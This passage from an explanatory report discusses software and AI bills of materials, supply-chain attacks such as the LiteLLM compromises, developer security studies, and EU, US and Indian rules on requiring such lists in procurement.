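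An organisation may produce a bill of materials and never use it. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) describes a podcast in which Friedman discussed this problem, including what organisations should do with SBOM data once they have it. A retailer could start small by checking its libraries against OSV every night and asking its model suppliers for hashes and ancestors. It would get little from a 50-element AIBOM that an engineer completed once and filed away.

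## Law, procurement and the case for building security in

A company that checks its bill of materials every night still depends on its suppliers to avoid flaws and fix the ones they miss. LiteLLM could have prevented the October 2026 attack by revoking one key in May. The most its customers could do was find out quickly and replace their own keys. This dependence is the basic case for security-aware development, in which developers look for security problems while they design and build software and models.

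### Why makers should act first

Repairs downstream are expensive because every customer has to make them. Suppose LiteLLM's engineers need 40 hours to find and remove a flaw before release. If they miss it and 10,000 companies each spend two hours on an urgent update, the customers lose 20,000 hours, and some will update too late. This comparison is a little unfair, because engineers who look for flaws before release also remove many that attackers would never have used. But even if only one flaw in 20 would have needed an urgent update, prevention would cost 40 × 20 = 800 hours for each update avoided. (These numbers are invented, and for a library with 50 users prevention could easily cost more than it saves.)

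Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. The retailer can compare the prices and features of two gateways in an afternoon, but it can't tell which company has left a master key in a public repository. Customers who can't recognise better security won't pay extra for it, so a careful supplier may lose to a cheaper one. Friedman and Leiserson give this as the economic reason for AIBOMs. If customers know more about the parts, suppliers have a reason to avoid poor ones.

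The company that could have prevented the harm often doesn't pay for it. When malicious releases of LiteLLM stole cloud credentials, the cloud customers faced the bills. At the July 2025 meeting of US government staff that Hamer and colleagues describe, several participants complained that no US law makes software producers liable when their products fail, even in ordinary conditions. Others replied that higher expectations would make producers cautious and slow innovation. An EU liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, so a company couldn't use it to recover a bill that a thief ran up on its cloud account.

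### What the guidance asks for

In November 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies published joint guidelines for secure AI development. NIST, the US standards institute, followed in July 2024 with SP 800-218A, which adapts its general framework for secure software development to AI models. Its recommendations include checking training data for signs of poisoning before using it and protecting model weights from tampering. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, turns similar advice into baseline requirements.

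| Stage | What the guidance asks for | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Work out who might attack the system and how; consider security when choosing a model | A backdoored chatbot that can issue large refunds without approval |
| Development | Check suppliers; keep track of models and data; document where they came from | A stranger's model under an abandoned account name |
| Deployment | Protect the infrastructure and the weights; prepare for incidents | LiteLLM's pipeline, where a scanner could read the publishing credentials |
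| Operation | Monitor the system's behaviour; deliver updates securely | Agent skills that turned malicious after publication |
| End of life (a separate stage in ETSI's standard) | Dispose of data and models securely | None of the cases so far |

A bill of materials belongs mainly to the development stage, where it is one of several records. Most of the other advice concerns what the maker does, which a list of parts can't show.

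These documents are voluntary, and following them gives a company little legal protection. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can presume that it complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for that purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the full set of standards on high-risk systems.

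### What developers of AI projects report

Guidance reflects what experts worry about. To find out what problems developers run into, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. The collection started from models with at least one like and one download, which excluded the most obscure ones.

Only about 1% of the discussions contained a word such as "vulnerability", so the researchers trained a small language model to find the other security discussions. This raised the total to 312,868, or 14% of all discussions. In a sample the researchers read, 13.3% of the posts were false alarms. If that rate holds across the full set, about 40,000 of these discussions are not about security, although the model must also have missed some that are.

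Only 320 of the discussions, about one in a thousand, mentioned a CVE. A nightly check of an SBOM against a vulnerability database would therefore miss most of what these developers discussed.

The researchers then studied 753 confirmed posts and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. One post could mention several of each:

| Area | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions | Examples of problems |
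|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Incompatible parts, unsafe model files |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 | Outdated or malicious libraries, access tokens with too many permissions |
| Models | 164 | 33 | Insecure generated code, manipulated prompts |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Leaked private data, malicious links in a dataset |

The study doesn't report how many problems developers fixed, and the number can't be worked out from the table, because suggestions count as solutions even if nobody tried them, and a software change can solve a problem with a model. Still, all six data solutions concerned keeping data private, and none dealt with poisoned or altered data, although 29 of the problem mentions did.

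The definition of a security problem is also very broad. The largest group, with 325 mentions, is incompatibilities, such as a program crashing because it doesn't recognise a file type. The researchers include such crashes because they can make a system unavailable, but many engineers would call them ordinary bugs. Without that group, system and software problems would still be the most common, at 620.

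These results support one part of the argument for building security in. Developers could often update, remove or replace a flawed library, but when a model was flawed they mostly changed the prompt or filtered the output, because they treated the model as something they couldn't alter. The retailer would be in the same position with its base model, so a laboratory that finds a flaw before release can alter the model in ways its customers can't. The study doesn't measure costs, and it covers only open-source projects.

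It also describes how attackers exploited a flaw to publish malicious packages of Ultralytics, a popular AI library, that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers noticed a discrepancy in the package on PyPI and worked out the problem together in a public thread with more than 150 interactions. As with LiteLLM, listing the package by name would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

Nguyen and colleagues want AIBOMs to include a model's known weaknesses, the origins of its data and how developers processed that data. Friedman and Leiserson consider data origins and processing history too hard to standardise yet. Both positions make sense, because developers most need information about the parts for which suppliers are least able to provide it.

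Adem, Çakıt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding security challenges in the software supply chain through causal relationships*, give another reason not to start with the bill of materials. They analysed how ten challenges affect one another and ranked insecure distribution, weak monitoring and incident response, and increasingly complex attacks as the most significant. The lack of a comprehensive SBOM, which they grouped with the unregulated use of open-source parts, was not in the top three. The ranking is only suggestive, because the method models influence between challenges and doesn't count attacks. However, insecure distribution describes both LiteLLM compromises well.

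### What happened when the US government asked for lists

The US government buys so much software that it should be able to make suppliers disclose the components in their products. At the July 2025 meeting, officials described how hard this was. Some vendors said they couldn't produce an SBOM. Others supplied a partial one, or said they used open-source software without naming it. Vendors also argued that agencies couldn't demand a full SBOM without a direct government requirement.

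Participants had found a few ways around this. One agency was large enough to insist. Another approach was to study how the software behaved, then ask the vendor for an SBOM to confirm the findings. Going to court over a contract was possible, but participants thought it would waste taxpayers' money.

Participants also doubted the value of some of the documents they received. One said that a vendor can follow a secure process and still ship insecure software, just as a clean kitchen can produce dangerous food. VEX statements were rare, partly because vendors feared that sharing vulnerability information would expose them to lawsuits. Yet participants thought compliance had driven most SBOM adoption, and they weren't sure how to get vendors to change without it.

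Participants in the meeting held by Hamer and colleagues didn't know what the minimum fields for an AI bill of materials should be, and they worried that AI companies would be as reluctant as software vendors had been. Anonymity probably made the participants franker, but 12 people can't represent the whole government.

### European law

The broadest SBOM duty is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must draw up a machine-readable SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu. This duty starts on 11 December 2027.

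The act sets a low minimum for what an SBOM must list. For a product built on LiteLLM, the list could stop at LiteLLM and leave out Starlette. A model inside a product might count as a component, but the SBOM duty doesn't mention training data. The act probably wouldn't cover the retailer's chatbot at all, because an ordinary shop website isn't the kind of product it regulates.

The act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, including those that put malicious code into a product. LiteLLM's October release looks like such an incident, if the act covers that version. A 24-hour deadline is slow for an attack that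 lasted 103 minutes, but it would help more with vulnerabilities such as the one LiteLLM disclosed in April, which took weeks to reach the CVE catalogue.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. Makers of high-risk systems must document the software components, training methods, and origin of the training data. Morgan Lewis describes some of the information these makers must give customers as "SBOM-type disclosures". That description fits the content, but Friedman and Leiserson point out that the act doesn't require an AIBOM. A company could meet the duty with a long written report that no program can search.

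In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the standards were late:

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, and some regulated products themselves | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Smaller companies can use a simplified documentation form. A chatbot that answers questions about orders would probably not be high-risk.

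One provision comes close to a duty to pass information along the AI supply chain. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model, tool or other component must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Under the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. It is unclear how a laboratory would make such an agreement when anyone can download its model without contacting it.

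Under the amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This avoids duplicate work, but it means that some AI products will comply partly by meeting the narrow SBOM duty.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A summary could show the retailer what kinds of sources its base model was trained on, but it wouldn't list the individual pages an engineer would need to trace poisoned text.

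### American law

Federal SBOM policy started with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, and people still disagree about what it required. Hamer and colleagues write that the order required companies selling software to the government to provide an SBOM, but the officials at their meeting agreed that the SBOM language was voluntary. Morgan Lewis supports the officials' reading, since the instructions that followed told agencies to obtain SBOMs "where appropriate".

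From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain each supplier's statement that it followed secure development practices, and CISA later produced a standard form. An executive order in January 2025 would have also required machine-readable evidence, but another order withdrew that plan in June.

On 23 January 2026, OMB also withdrew the requirement for the supplier's statement. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a single approach for every agency. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) tells agencies to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. Agencies may still use the form and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. For cloud services, OMB advises them to ask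 for an SBOM of the software actually running.

Executive Order 14028 remains in effect, but each agency now decides for itself whether to demand an SBOM. The officials who met in 2025 can therefore show a reluctant vendor a written basis for asking for one, but they still lack the direct requirement that the vendors said was missing.

A few industries have stricter rules. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for an internet-connected medical device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and the agency may refuse an application if the SBOM is inadequate. For connected cars, the Commerce Department first proposed that manufacturers and importers file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department let them keep records of their supply-chain checks instead and provide them on request. According to the law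 firm Morgan Lewis, an SBOM can serve as such a record.

Defence law has started to address AI more directly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, and to apply it through its contracts. The effect on suppliers depends on the contract terms.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies mostly on cooperation. It creates a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. It also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and rules out using that part of the order to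 create a licensing system. The order does not mention bills of materials, though they could help companies act on the clearinghouse's warnings.

### Which rules require an AIBOM

India has gone further than the EU or the United States in giving official advice on AIBOMs. In July 2025, its national cybersecurity response team, CERT-In, published technical guidelines that cover AIBOMs alongside SBOMs and lists of hardware. India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires the firms it supervises to obtain SBOMs for their critical systems.

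| Rule | SBOM | AIBOM |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Required from December 2027 | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Not required by name | Not required, though high-risk systems need much of the same information |
| US Executive Order 14028 and OMB's 2026 policy | Each agency decides | Not required |
| US medical device law | Required for connected devices | Not required |
| US connected-car rule | One way to keep the required records | Not required |
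| US Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| India's CERT-In guidelines | Recommended | Recommended |
| SEBI's rules for financial firms | Required for critical systems | Not required |

No general EU or US rule requires an AIBOM, so a customer who wants one has to ask for it in a contract. Because there are no agreed minimum contents, the supplier can decide what to include.

### Joining contracts to an agreed list

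Friedman and Leiserson propose working out the AIBOM's fields and building demand for it at the same time. They worry that experts will discuss the fields for years if no customers are waiting for the result. But if governments require AIBOMs before anyone agrees on the fields, each customer will ask for something different, and suppliers will probably oppose the whole idea.

The first proposed step is a contract clause that customers could use now. It would require a supplier to keep an inventory of everything in its AI system, including software, models, datasets, tools and outside services. The inventory would have to let the supplier quickly assess whether a new vulnerability or other risk affects the system. The supplier would also need a machine-readable SBOM, but wouldn't have to give the customer either document.

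The payment card industry's security standard already has a similar rule. It requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the third-party components in it, without prescribing the details. A US law also sets a precedent for asking suppliers about particular parts by requiring government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

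Under such a clause, a customer could have asked every AI supplier in May 2026 whether its product included the malicious Mistral package, but would have had to trust the answers. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would discourage lying. The clause also covers only components "incorporated into or configured as part of" an AI system, which excludes the scanner that exposed LiteLLM's credentials in March.

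The second step is an agreed list of minimum elements. Their draft legislation would give a government official 540 days to finalise the list with a working group from industry, universities and civil society. The official would have to consider 21 suggested fields but could choose others. Within 180 days of finishing the list, the official would have to order a change to the procurement rules to require an AIBOM in every contract for an AI system.

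If such a law took effect on 1 January 2027, the list would be due in late June 2028 and the order in late December 2028. The draft sets no deadline for the rule change itself, so the first compulsory AIBOMs might not arrive until 2029. That is slow for AI, but a short deadline also has drawbacks. The 60-day deadline for the SBOM elements in 2021 came after nearly three years of public discussion.

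The contract clause seems the better half of the proposal, because it requires a result that a customer can test and can be used before the list is ready. Friedman and Leiserson want an independent nonprofit to lead the work on the list. Their own institute is a nonprofit that brings such groups together, so it might benefit. However, a neutral organiser would address their complaint that the G7 did not consult widely enough.

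### Objections to making lists compulsory

Companies complain about cost, and the complaint is reasonable for AIBOMs. Tools can produce much of an SBOM automatically, but Rajbahadur and colleagues could automatically fill only 40% of AIBOM fields for other organisations' models. A model's supplier should find the work easier because it has its own training records. An agreed format would also help, because the supplier could give every customer the same AIBOM. The cost is hardest to justify for fields that nobody plans to use.

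AI companies also want to protect their trade secrets, but a mandate need not make the list public. *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, an online guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, explains that a manufacturer has to give its SBOM only to the authorities, and only when they make a reasoned request. For sensitive training data, Friedman and Leiserson would have the supplier openly mark what it left out, or let an outside assessor confirm that the data meets a given requirement. A European customer could then learn that a dataset complied with privacy law without seeing its sources. This would protect the secret but wouldn't help the customer search for a poisoned source.

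A list could also guide attackers by showing them which companies use a vulnerable version. This risk is probably small for widely used software, because attackers can already study open-source code and scan the internet for exposed systems. The attacker who went straight to LiteLLM's key tables in April didn't need a customer's SBOM. A leaked list of a company's internal systems would be more useful to attackers, and a government database holding thousands of lists would be an attractive target. It therefore seems safer for suppliers to keep the lists and share them on request, as the connected-car rule allows.

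OMB objects that the paperwork doesn't improve security. It wrote that the earlier policy "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", though its memo offered no measurements. Supporters don't have good measurements either, and the review of Log4j found little evidence that SBOMs had helped. Friedman and Leiserson agree that AIBOMs do little for customers' security "in and of themselves", but argue that they let people respond to new information. A customer could check whether a supplier's paperwork does this by asking, once or twice a year, whether a product contains a particular version of a library, and timing the answer.

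The last worry is that the work will fall on volunteers. Many of the libraries in the retailer's chatbot come from people who never signed a contract and earn nothing from the chatbot. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and the AI Act exempts open-source tools from its requirement for written agreements. A company that sells a product therefore has to list the volunteers' libraries itself, which it can usually do without their help.

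A participant at the 2025 meeting reported that some companies were making their projects open source to qualify for exemptions and avoid the paperwork. Companies may also pass customers' questions on to open-source volunteers, who will get more questions as the European deadlines approach. Some participants wanted more support for small open-source projects. They pointed to Apache Airflow, a workflow tool whose developers had outside help to audit its dependencies and find or create alternatives.
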